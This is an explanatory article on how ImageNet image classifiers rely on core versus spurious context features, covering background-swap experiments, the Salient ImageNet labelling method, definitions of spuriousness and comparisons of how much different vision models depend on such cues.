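# Labelling core and spurious features in ImageNet, and comparing how much vision models rely on them

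## How image classifiers come to rely on context

An image classifier is a neural network that names the object in a photograph, choosing from a fixed list. Researchers judge these networks mostly by accuracy, the share of photographs they name correctly. Accuracy does not measure which part of the picture the network used. A network may recognise an otter by its fur, which is a core feature because it is part of the animal. It may also recognise a band aid by the fingers around it, which are a spurious feature because they often appear with band aids but are not part of them. Everything outside the object, including the background and any other objects, is context. Since 2021 researchers have built datasets, chiefly Salient ImageNet and Hard ImageNet, that separate objects from their context, and have used them to rank vision models by how much they rely on context.

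### ImageNet and the path from pixels to a class score

Nearly all of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of object recognition in the early 2010s. The usual version has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Another 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, are used for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the makers sent the names of each class to image search engines, in several languages, and then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that the object was in the picture. Each picture has exactly one label, whatever else it shows.

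The label names the object but doesn't give its position, and the object often fills a modest part of the image. It covers 35.8% of the image area in the average class, and about 24% across the 537 classes with the smallest objects. The rest is whatever people photographed along with it. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which a program must also draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object "rather than its image context". But only about 40% of the training images have such boxes, and the plain classification task doesn't use them.

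*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual network, or ResNet, a common type of image classifier. A ResNet takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through dozens of layers. Each layer turns the output of the previous one into a stack of maps, and each map has high values where the picture contains the pattern it responds to. After the last of these layers, the network averages each map over all positions, leaving one number per map. These numbers make up the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls each number a neural feature. ResNet-50, a widely used version with 50 layers, has 2,048 of them.

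The final step is a weighted sum. Write $r_j$ for the activation of neural feature $j$ and $w_{ij}$ for the weight that connects it to class $i$. Leaving aside a constant for each class, the score of class $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j .$$

A function called the softmax turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities, and the network answers with the class that scores highest.

The sum treats all neural features alike, whether they respond to the object or to its surroundings. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, show a neural feature that apparently responds to mountains. It helps to predict the classes volcano and valley, where the mountain is all or part of the thing named, but also alpine ibex, marmot and ski, where the mountain is in the background.

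### Why training for accuracy rewards context

Training adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. The loss depends on the network's answer, not on which part of the picture the answer was based on. Singla and Feizi recount a well-known case in which a network trained to tell cows from camels learned to associate green pasture with cows, because most of the cows in its training photographs stood on pasture. The network then failed to recognize cows on sandy beaches.

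A hypothetical example shows why a network learns to use the background. In a set of 1,000 training photographs, half show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The animal can be identified by its shape in 900 of them, but is too small or blurred in the other 100. A network that uses shape alone gets the 900 right and guesses on the rest, for about 950 correct answers. If it also treats grass as evidence for "cow" and sand as evidence for "camel", it gets about 95 of the unclear 100 right, which raises the total to about 995, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. Test photographs normally come from the same source as training photographs, so accuracy rises on the test too, and the network appears to have become better at recognising the animals.

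Training does not restrict a model to using grass only when it is unclear whether an image shows a cow. Grass can affect the cow score of every image, so even a plainly visible cow can score lower for standing on a beach. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) write in *Noise or Signal* that a model can improve its performance by using "any generalizing correlation" between images and labels. According to Singla and colleagues, ordinary training cannot guide a model to give some regions of the image more weight than others.

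Context is still legitimate evidence. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use it too, and that a blurred or distorted object may be unrecognisable without its background. But accuracy does not measure how much a model depends on context when the object is in full view, and therefore how badly it will do where the usual surroundings are missing.

### Architectures and kinds of pretraining

How much a model relies on context could vary with its architecture and training. Researchers have therefore compared models that differ in these respects, and Singla and colleagues compared 42.

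A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, applies the same small filters, often 3 by 3 positions in size, across the whole image. Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image gradually, over many layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead adapted a design from language processing, called the vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches (for example, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels), turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for its position. In every layer, self-attention then updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the patches. The vector for a patch of cow can therefore include information from a patch of grass in the far corner from the first layer onwards. One extra vector, the class token,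 goes through the same layers, and its final state serves as the penultimate layer.

The vision transformer has few built-in assumptions about how images are organised, and must learn even which patches are neighbours from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation (constraints that keep a network from memorising its examples), the models were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, they matched or outperformed the ResNets. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* that the vision transformers in their comparison were trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, while a variant called DeiT uses only ordinary ImageNet but relies on heavy alteration of the training images. A gap between a transformer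 and a ResNet may therefore come from differences in training data or method rather than architecture.

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network acquires its neural features. Supervised pretraining, described above, uses images with class labels, while self-supervised pretraining uses images without them. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), makes two altered copies of the same photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it. It trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and to keep them apart from the vectors of other photographs. The trained network has neural features but no classes. To turn it into a classifier, researchers freeze it and train a single linear layer on top, using labels. These labels determine the weights $w_{ij}$ but do not affect the neural features.

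Image-text pretraining replaces the labels with captions and other text from the web. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a family of models called CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. Each model has an image encoder, which can be a ResNet or a vision transformer, and a text encoder that produces vectors in the same space. Training on batches of 32,768 pairs raises the similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own text, and lowers its similarity to the vectors of the other texts in the batch.

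A CLIP model can classify images without any labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a cow". The text encoder turns each text into a vector, and the model chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. These text vectors replace the weights $w_{ij}$ that a linear layer would learn from labels, so they depend on the wording of the class names. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

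Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, replaces each training image $x$ with the worst slightly altered version of it, the one with the highest loss, and trains the network to get that version right:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

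where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the label, $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted small changes $\delta$. The product is a robust model, which tiny changes to the pixels fool less easily. Robust models matter here mainly for a side effect: people find their neural features easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks.

### Swapping whole backgrounds

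Before researchers labelled individual features, they often measured how much classifiers relied on context by replacing the entire background. Xiao and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-9 to do this. They needed to know where the object was in each image, but too few images in each of the 1,000 classes had bounding boxes, so they merged related classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They used an algorithm called GrabCut to trace each object's outline, then pasted the cut-out onto a different background. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another image of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class. In Mixed-Next, it comes from the next class on the list, so all objects of one class get backgrounds from the same wrong class.

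A ResNet-50 that they trained on a larger set of unedited images from the nine classes got 96.3% of the original test images right, 89.9% of Mixed-Same, 75.6% of Mixed-Rand and 71.2% of Mixed-Next. The drop on Mixed-Same shows that cutting and pasting can lower accuracy even when the new background suits the object, because it leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. They therefore measured reliance on background by comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same instead of with the originals. The gap was 14.3 points for this network. It ranged from 13 to 22 points across the networks they trained on the nine classes and from 6 to 14 points across networks trained on the whole of ImageNet. They found that neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger number of images explained the difference.

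Their other experiments give strong evidence that backgrounds carry information and that networks use it. Networks trained only on images without the object still classified 40 to 50% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the cut-out objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class instead. More accurate ImageNet models tended to have smaller gaps, although they were also better at predicting the class from the background alone. Training on Mixed-Rand images almost closed the gap, but the network then classified only 73% of the original images correctly, compared with 86% for one trained on the originals.

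Researchers still use the technique. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) placed cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or noise backgrounds as controls.

But a background swap changes everything around the object at once. If a network stops recognising an insect on a new background, the flower may have mattered, or the leaves, or the colour of the light, and the gap in accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. Xiao and colleagues leave open which parts of the background matter most. The measure also groups many ImageNet classes together. Its "dog" class covers 116 of them and its "insect" class 27, so a cue that matters a great deal for one species of beetle can disappear in the average. The nine broad classes together cover 370 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and band aids are not among them.

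The obvious alternative is to guess a cue and test it, for example by photographing cows on beaches. Singla and Feizi object that someone has to think of the cue first, and that a network may depend on one that nobody thought of. Singla and colleagues cite a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise particular hospital systems, partly from a metal token visible on the scan. Few people would probably have thought to test for the token, and ImageNet would require separate guesses for each of its thousand classes.

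Researchers still need a way to find and label the individual cues that a network has learned for each class, without guessing them beforehand. They also need a way to compare how much different models rely on those cues when the models also differ in architecture, training data and accuracy.

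## What makes a visual feature core or spurious for a class

Someone has to decide which of the cues a network has learned belong to the object. Singla and Feizi count a feature as core if it is "always a part of the object definition", and as spurious if it only tends to appear with the object. Appearing often does not make a feature core, so fingers would still be a spurious feature of band aids even if every band aid in ImageNet were on a finger.

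### The first wording and why it failed

Singla and Feizi first used a different test, telling workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. The workers then marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", because a dog is still recognisable when its limbs are missing from the picture.

The workers had applied the test correctly. It measures whether a feature is necessary for recognition, and most objects have more recognisable parts than people need to identify them. People can identify a dog by its head if the legs are hidden, and probably by its body and tail if the head is hidden. If workers tested the parts one at a time, they would label nearly all of them spurious, just like the lawn the dog is standing on.

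Singla and Feizi therefore switched from asking whether a feature is needed to recognise an object to asking whether it is part of the object. In the final study, workers decided whether a highlighted pattern was part of the main object, some other object or the background. Similar patterns can get different answers for different classes. In the instructions, for example, legs are part of a lobster but not part of a maillot, a garment that dancers wear.

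### The graphical model

Singla and Feizi also give a more formal definition in Appendix G of their paper. It uses a graph from Khani and Liang (2020), whose *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* is about what happens when a model loses access to a spurious feature. The graph has three random variables: the label $L$, the core features $C$ and the spurious features $S$. The core features influence both of the others, and there is no direct link between the label and the spurious features. It follows that

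$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C).$$

The label and the spurious features are independent once the core features are known. Water in a photograph makes an otter more likely, because otters and water often appear together. But if all the animal's core features are already known, the water adds no information about whether it is an otter. Singla and Feizi connect this to Reichenbach's common cause principle. Under this principle, if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is held fixed.

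They admit that even this definition is incomplete, because the graph may leave out other confounding factors. For example, suppose two species look almost identical and most photographs of one come from zoos. A fence then helps tell the species apart even when the animal is in full view, so the label and the fence are not independent given the visible features.

The equation also can't identify the core features by itself. If a dog's head is enough to determine the label, the limbs add no information, and the equation holds with the limbs in place of $S$. The workers reached the same result with the first wording. Someone has to decide beforehand which features go into $C$, and Singla and Feizi decide by asking what is part of the object.

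Other formal definitions have a similar gap. *Hard ImageNet*, by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, describes spurious features as ones that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the true labelling function, the rule that gives each image its correct label. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* defines spurious representations using minimal sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the input that keep everything relevant to the label and as little else as possible. But nobody can write down the true labelling function for "otter", so researchers still need people to judge what belongs to the object in ImageNet photographs.

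### Background, co-occurring objects and harmful features

The background is the part of the image behind the main object. A co-occurring object is a separate thing in the picture, and it can be in front of the main object or touching it, as fingers touch a band aid. The two are hard to distinguish in practice. Singla and Feizi's instructions list a flower behind a bee as background but flowers beside a groom as another object. This doesn't affect their labels, since both count as spurious.

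A background or another object in the image is a spurious feature of a class only if it often appears with that class. One photograph of a freight car beside a bird feeder does not make bird feeders a spurious feature of freight cars.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues also consider how the classifier uses the feature. They write that spurious features are difficult to define properly. They start with correlation: a feature, such as a bird feeder, is correlated with a class if it often appears with objects of that class, but some images of those objects lack the feature and some images with the feature lack the objects. They call the feature spurious only if a classifier has learned to use it as evidence for the class. Singla and Feizi's definition does not include this condition, although in practice they only label features that a network has learned.

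Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. About 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Several classifiers predict "hummingbird" when given a photograph of a feeder without a bird.

They describe two kinds of harm. In a spurious class extension, the classifier applies the class to images that contain only the feature, such as when it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". This need not lower accuracy on the usual test, which may contain few such images. A spurious shared feature appears with two classes but more often with one of them. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more of the training images with a jet are of fireboats, so classifiers mistake fountains for fireboats. The feeder causes both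 kinds of harm, because classifiers also label bees on a feeder "hummingbird", and "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

This definition of harm leaves out errors caused by the absence of a spurious feature. A network may miss a cow on a beach because there is no grass. If grass alone never makes the network answer "cow", grass does not count as harmful, even though the network depends on it.

### Hard cases for the definition

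A feature is core or spurious only in relation to a class. The neural feature for mountains, for example, is core for volcano but spurious for ski and alpine ibex. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, give a similar example of a neural feature for flowers that is core for daisy and spurious for monarch butterfly. They criticise most earlier benchmarks for using one list of spurious features for all classes. Of the spurious features they report for ImageNet, 63.8% are also core for some other class. The body of a car, for instance, is core for several classes of car but spurious for "car wheel", since it is not part of the wheel.

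Neuhaus and colleagues see a weakness in this overlap. The network that supplied the features has only 2,048 neural features for 1,000 classes, and they point out that some features are labelled core for one class and spurious for another even though the images look quite different. Some sharing is unavoidable, since five labels per class make 5,000 labels, an average of more than two per neural feature. The figure of 63.8% may therefore include both cases where the same pattern plays different roles, as mountains apparently do, and cases where a single neural feature responds to several unrelated patterns.

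The mountain example also shows that "part of the object" applies less naturally to places than to animals. A volcano is usually a mountain, but a valley lies between mountains, and it is debatable whether the mountains are part of the valley or only its edges. Workers labelled the feature core for valley, which seems reasonable because it is hard to picture a valley without higher ground around it.

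The keys around a space bar are more clearly spurious under the definition, because they are parts of the keyboard but not of the space bar. Recognition is harder to separate from them, since a plain strip of plastic is recognisable as a space bar largely because it sits below the other keys. Moayeri and colleagues note that the keys take up more of the image and contain more detail than the uniformly coloured bar. Singla and Feizi had five neural features labelled for this class, and all five were judged spurious. More generally, *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that spurious cues in ImageNet backgrounds tend to be stronger where the core features are smaller, and that the strength of these cues is also related to the position of the core features in the image.

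Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of a correlated feature requires some images of the object without the feature. If every photograph of a space bar also showed other keys, those keys would not count as a correlated feature. Singla and Feizi's definition has no such requirement. But if no photograph showed a space bar without other keys, accuracy on ordinary images could not distinguish a network that had learned to recognise space bars from one that had learned to recognise keyboards.

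A patio, unlike a space bar, often fills much of the image, but Moayeri and colleagues suggest that models may still rely on the furniture on it. The furniture is spurious because a patio without chairs is still a patio. The abandoned removal test gives the right answer here, although it gave the wrong one for a dog's limbs.

A core feature must always be part of the object. A flame is therefore spurious for the matchstick class, since an unlit match has none, although one could argue that it is part of a burning match. The flame can still be the best evidence in an image. Singla and colleagues point out that a bright flame may hide the stick almost completely. In one of their examples, most of the matchstick lies outside the image, and the network classifies it correctly because it recognises the flame.

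### Context as legitimate evidence

The matchstick example supports an objection to treating reliance on spurious features as a fault. A good classifier should use context when it makes the right answer more probable, as grass and sand did for the blurred cows and camels.

The graphical model is compatible with this objection, because it makes context uninformative only when all the core features are known, and many photographs hide some of them. When the cow is in full view, the grass should no longer affect the answer, but with ordinary training it still can.

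The objection therefore justifies some use of context, but it does not show that networks use the right amount. Whether they do depends on how often the spurious features they have learned lead to correct answers and how often they lead to mistakes.

### When spurious features help and when they hurt

In Appendix B of *Core Risk Minimization*, Singla and colleagues examine this question class by class, without adding noise to the images. They look directly at the neural features of the robust ResNet-50 that they used for labelling. For a given class, they take a set of images and calculate the mean activation $\bar r_j$ of each neural feature $j$ over the set. If the class has $n$ core features, the core feature value of the set is the average of their means:

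$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \text{ core}} \bar r_j .$$

The spurious feature value is the same average over the spurious features of the class.

They then compare two sets of images. One contains the images of the class that the network classified correctly, and its core feature value is $v_{\text{right}}$. The other contains images of other classes that the network wrongly assigned to this class, and its core feature value is $v_{\text{wrong}}$. The relative difference between them is

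$$\frac{v_{\text{wrong}} - v_{\text{right}}}{\max(v_{\text{wrong}},\, v_{\text{right}})},$$

which is negative when the wrongly assigned images activate the core features less than the correct ones do. They calculate the same quantity for the spurious features.

In 101 of the 324 classes with at least one core and one spurious feature, core and spurious activations differed in opposite directions between images wrongly assigned to the class and correctly assigned ones. In 84 of these 101 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher spurious activations and lower core activations. Singla and colleagues conclude that spurious features were harmful in these classes because they led the network to detect an object that wasn't there. For example, the network classified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In the other 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so the spurious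 features helped by favouring true members of the class. Singla and colleagues give the share of harmful cases as 85%, although 84 out of 101 is 83%.

The result is good evidence that this network often makes mistakes because of context, but weaker evidence that spurious features do more harm than good overall. The 84 classes are about a quarter of those examined, and in the other 223 the two differences did not have opposite signs. The analysis also counts only images wrongly assigned to a class, so it leaves out images that the network missed because their usual context was absent, like the cow on the beach. Counting them would increase the measured harm. And because the analysis compares averages, it doesn't measure how many correct answers, like the one for the matchstick, depended on a spurious feature.

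The image selection probably also favours finding harm. The network predicted the same class for every image in both sets, so each image scored highest for that class. Images without the object usually have weaker core features, so their high scores must come from something else, often the context. More classes should therefore fall on the harmful side even if context were useful for most photographs.

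Finally, the analysis covers a single, robust network. In the same paper, a robust ResNet-50 classified 82% of the test images correctly, compared with 92% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so an ordinary network might make different mistakes. The labels also cover only five neural features per class. Singla and colleagues write that the role of spurious features varies from class to class, and that removing them completely may have unintended consequences.

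### Why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Earlier work gave two reasons why a model's accuracy may fall when it loses a spurious feature. The core features may be too noisy to determine the answer, as with a blurred cow, or removing the spurious feature may damage them. Khani and Liang show that accuracy can fall even when neither applies. They explain that when a model has more features than training examples, the examples don't fully determine what it learns, and a spurious feature changes how the model fills in the rest.

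Their simplest example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The correct answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$ for some number $\alpha$. Since $s$ depends only on the core features, it adds no information about $y$ beyond what they contain, as the graphical model requires. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$, and it contains no information about the effect of $z_2$.

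Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in linear models of this kind. A model without the spurious feature puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$, for a sum of squares of 4. A model with the spurious feature can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, for a sum of only 2. Its prediction is then

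$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2,$$

while the model without the spurious feature predicts $2z_1$.

The model with the spurious feature is therefore more accurate whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, and exactly right when $\alpha = 2$. When $\alpha = -2$, its error is twice the other model's. Removing $s$ can thus help or hurt, depending on whether the spurious feature and the correct answer are related to $z_2$ in similar ways. With more core features, removing $s$ can lower the error for some groups of test examples while raising it for others. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data, so that the spurious feature is equally common with every answer, doesn't guarantee that removing it will help.

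Khani and Liang's proofs concern linear regression without noise, which is much simpler than a network that learns its own features from pixels. But they also trained convolutional networks on three datasets, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. There, the task was to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person was wearing earrings. Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy, but the effect varied by group, from a 30% gain to a 7% loss. Networks that kept the feature lost substantial accuracy when Khani and Liang changed it at test time. In another CelebA experiment, removing hair colour made the network less robust to changes in whether the person was wearing earrings.

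## How Salient ImageNet finds and labels learned features

Singla and Feizi start with the neural features of one trained network, because nobody can look through 1.28 million photographs and list the cues that a network might learn from them. For each class, they keep the few features that matter most and have workers judge what pattern each one responds to. They then use the same features to find those patterns in many more photographs.

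### One robust network supplies the features

The network is a robust ResNet-50. It was adversarially trained on images altered by changes $\delta$ with an $\ell_2$ length of at most 3, so the squared changes to the pixel values sum to at most 9. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these range from 0 to 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly across them moves each value by less than 1% of that range.

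Singla and Feizi chose a robust network because its neural features often correspond to something a person can name. Altering an image step by step to make one of these features more active strengthens a recognisable pattern in the picture. With an ordinary network, the same procedure tends to produce changes that people can't see.

The robust network is much less accurate than most of the models it helps to test. Neuhaus and colleagues measured its accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test images at 57.9%, compared with 84.8% for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained in the ordinary way on the same classes. The low accuracy doesn't make the labels less useful as long as better models rely on the same cues.

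### Choosing five neural features per class

The network has 2,048 neural features, and judging every one of them for every class would take about two million judgements. Singla and Feizi keep only those that contribute most to the class score. For class $i$, they collect the training images that the network assigns to the class and calculate the mean activation $\bar r_j(i)$ of each neural feature $j$ over these images. They then multiply it by the weight that connects the neural feature to the class:

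$$\mathrm{IV}_{ij} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{ij}.$$

This product is the importance of neural feature $j$ for class $i$. The importances of all 2,048 neural features add up to the average score of the class on these images, excluding the constant. The neural features are ranked by importance, and the top five go on to the next step. Neuhaus and colleagues got the same top five when they averaged over the images labelled with the class instead of those assigned to it.

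The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a network has only five neural features, and that we keep the top three for "otter".

| Pattern | Mean activation | Weight for "otter" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Water | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Whiskers | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Fish in the mouth | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| Sky | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Fur, water and whiskers are selected. Sky is left out because it has almost no weight for the class, although it is the most active of the five features. The fish is left out because it is rare. If its activation is 1.0 in one otter photograph in ten and zero in the rest, it adds 1.2 to the score in each photograph where it appears, twice what fur adds on average. But its mean contribution over all the photographs is only 0.12. The importance measure therefore favours features that are present in most images of a class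 over features that are decisive in a few.

Singla and Feizi ignored the network's mistakes at this step because selecting features based on mistakes can miss features the network relies on. An earlier method chose the neural features that were most informative about whether the network would misclassify an image. If a network classifies every band aid correctly because of the fingers in the image, the fingers don't help predict mistakes, so the earlier method overlooks them.

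### Three ways to show what a neural feature responds to

A neural feature is a number, so workers need to see what makes it high. Singla and Feizi first show them the five images that activate it most, out of those the network assigns to the class. The feature probably responds to a pattern that all five share, but photographs of the same kind of animal may have several patterns in common. In one example, the possible patterns include ground, water and sky.

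A neural activation map narrows this down by showing where in the image the neural feature is active. Singla and Feizi take the map that the ResNet averages to get the neural feature, rescale its values to between 0 and 1, and enlarge it to the size of the image. In a ResNet-50, the original map has only 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, and the enlarged map is blurry. Workers see it as a heatmap over the photograph, with the highest values in red. In the example with ground, water and sky, the red area is on the ground.

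The rescaling stretches the values of every map to the same range, so a map shows where a neural feature is most active but not how active it is. An image with only a faint trace of the pattern can produce a heatmap as red as any other, so the maps are meaningful mainly for images that strongly activate the neural feature.

Sometimes the red area covers two things at once, such as a cougar and the wires of a fence. For these cases Singla and Feizi add a feature attack, which alters the image $x$ to make the neural feature as active as possible:

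$$x' = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} r_j(x+\delta).$$

The limit $\rho$ controls how much the attack may change the image. Salient ImageNet sets it to 500 and takes 25 steps, each in the direction that raises the activation fastest. In the cougar image, the attack strengthens the wires, which shows that the neural feature responds to the wires and not to the animal.

The workers hardly used the feature attacks. In the reasons they gave for their answers, "highlighted", which referred to the neural activation maps, appears more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which referred to the attacks, 29 times. The instructions had told them to ignore the attacks unless the red area of the map covered several objects. In practice, the labels depend mostly on which areas the maps highlight.

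### Five workers vote

Each task covered one class and one neural feature. Alongside the visualisations, the worker saw the class's name, its broader category, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The worker then chose whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a reason. For one neural feature of the class "barn spider", all five workers chose the main object, and four of them mentioned the spider's legs in their reasons, so Salient ImageNet labelled the feature core.

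Five workers judged each pair of class and feature, and the majority decided the label, whether the vote was unanimous or three to two. Votes for "separate object" and "background" both counted as votes for spurious, so a feature with two votes for the main object, two for the background and one for a separate object was labelled spurious.

Singla and Feizi accepted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more, and they rejected short or generic reasons. They paid 10 cents per task, or about 8 dollars an hour, so a judgement took about 45 seconds on average. That is enough time to see whether a red patch lies on a spider, but probably too little to think through whether mountains are part of a valley.

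### The two releases

The first release of Salient ImageNet covers 232 classes, because labelling all 1,000 was expensive. Singla and Feizi chose the classes on which an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 were most and least accurate. They measured accuracy both over the images labelled with a class and over the images the network assigned to it. Singla and colleagues later had workers label the other 768 classes in the same way and merged the results into Salient ImageNet-1M.

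| | First release | Salient ImageNet-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of class and neural feature | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Core | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Spurious | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with all five features spurious | 3 | 15 |
| Images | 52,521 | 1,281,167 |

Choosing classes with extreme accuracies seems to have made little difference to how often workers found a spurious feature. They judged 13.8% of the pairs spurious in the first 232 classes and 12.2% in the other 768.

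Some neural features are spurious for several classes. One, which appears to detect water, is spurious for black swan, American coot, drake, red-breasted merganser and hippopotamus. Singla and Feizi also use shared features to explain why a network might confuse two classes. For example, tree branches are a spurious feature of both the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a small bird. Food is a spurious feature of "plate" that also matters for "ice cream".

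### From five images to 260

Workers labelled each pair from five images, but testing a model requires masks for many more. Singla and Feizi assume, for example, that a neural feature that responds to fingers in five photographs of band aids also does so in other band aid photographs. For each pair, they took the 65 training images in the class that most activated the feature, about 5% of the class, and used their neural activation maps as soft masks. The same image can be among the top 65 for several features, so the first release has about 226 images per class instead of 325.

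Salient ImageNet tested the assumption only for the 160 spurious features. For each feature, a new group of five workers saw the heatmaps of the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked of the 65 images, and judged whether both sets focused on the same thing. Most workers answered "same" for 152 of the features, or 95%.

Singla and colleagues looked further down the activation ranking, at the top 260 images, or about 20% of a class. For each of the 5,000 pairs, they showed workers 15 of these images: the five with the lowest activations and ten chosen at random from the rest. The images were split into three panels by activation. Workers marked any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel, then judged whether all three panels focused on the same pattern. According to the main text, a pair passed if most of the five workers answered "same" to both questions,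 but an appendix describes a stricter rule requiring four of the five.

Overall, 4,763 pairs (95.26%) passed. The rate was 96.48% for core features (4,216 of 4,370) and 86.83% for spurious features (547 of 630). The "1M" in the dataset's name refers to the 1,096,160 masks from the core pairs that passed (4,216 pairs with 260 images each). Many images have more than one mask, so the masks cover 565,950 different images.

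One would expect a lower rate for spurious features. Nearly every photograph of an otter shows fur, but only some show water, so images far enough down the ranking have no water in them. Singla and colleagues argue that a network learns to associate a pattern with a class only if a sufficiently large number of the class's images contain it, but that number can be below 260. For example, a whole bird feeder is visible in only 15% of the hummingbird images, or about 195 in a class of 1,300. The top 260 must therefore include images without a whole feeder, and the neural activation maps of those images still highlight something.

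The check tests only whether the maps highlight the same pattern from image to image. Workers did not judge again whether the pattern was part of the object, so a mislabelled feature could pass as easily as a correctly labelled one.

### Where the test images come from

Singla and colleagues split Salient ImageNet-1M into a test set and a training set. For each of the five neural features of every class, they put the 65 images with the highest activations into the test set, for a total of 226,946 images. The remaining 1,054,221 became the training set. They considered ImageNet's usual 50 test images per class too few because they wanted many images with masks for every spurious feature.

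The two sets together contain 1,281,167 images, the same number as ImageNet's training split, so the test images come from that split too. The dataset's website, University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset*, lists 6,405,835 masks, which is five per image, one for each neural feature. Most of these masks are outside the top 260, and Singla and colleagues warn that they may be of lower quality and suggest that users set their own cut-off.

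Almost any model trained on ImageNet has thus already seen the test images and their labels. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 92.2% of them correctly. Singla and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on only the other 1,054,221 images, and it got 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from their shorter training without data augmentation, but part probably comes from the ordinary model having already seen the test images. A zero-shot CLIP model was not trained on ImageNet's labels, so it lacks this advantage and is harder to compare fairly with the others.

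Salient ImageNet includes each image because it activates some neural feature of the robust network more than about 95% of the images in its class do, so the images are not a representative sample of otter photographs. They are suitable for testing whether a model uses water when there is a lot of it.

### Whether one network's cues stand for those of all models

The labels describe what one robust ResNet-50 learned, but researchers also use the dataset to test transformers, self-supervised models and CLIP. Singla and colleagues added noise to the region of a single spurious feature and measured how much the accuracy of four non-robust models fell. For one background feature of the loggerhead turtle, accuracy fell by 74 percentage points for a ResNet-50, 35 for EfficientNet-B7 (another convolutional network), 31 for a vision transformer and 54 for a CLIP transformer. For a background feature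 of the three-toed sloth, the falls were 65, 25, 5 and 68 points in the same order, and the CLIP model got none of the noisy images right. The cues found in the robust network therefore matter to other models, but to very different degrees. Noise can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the cue, especially where the mask overlaps the animal.

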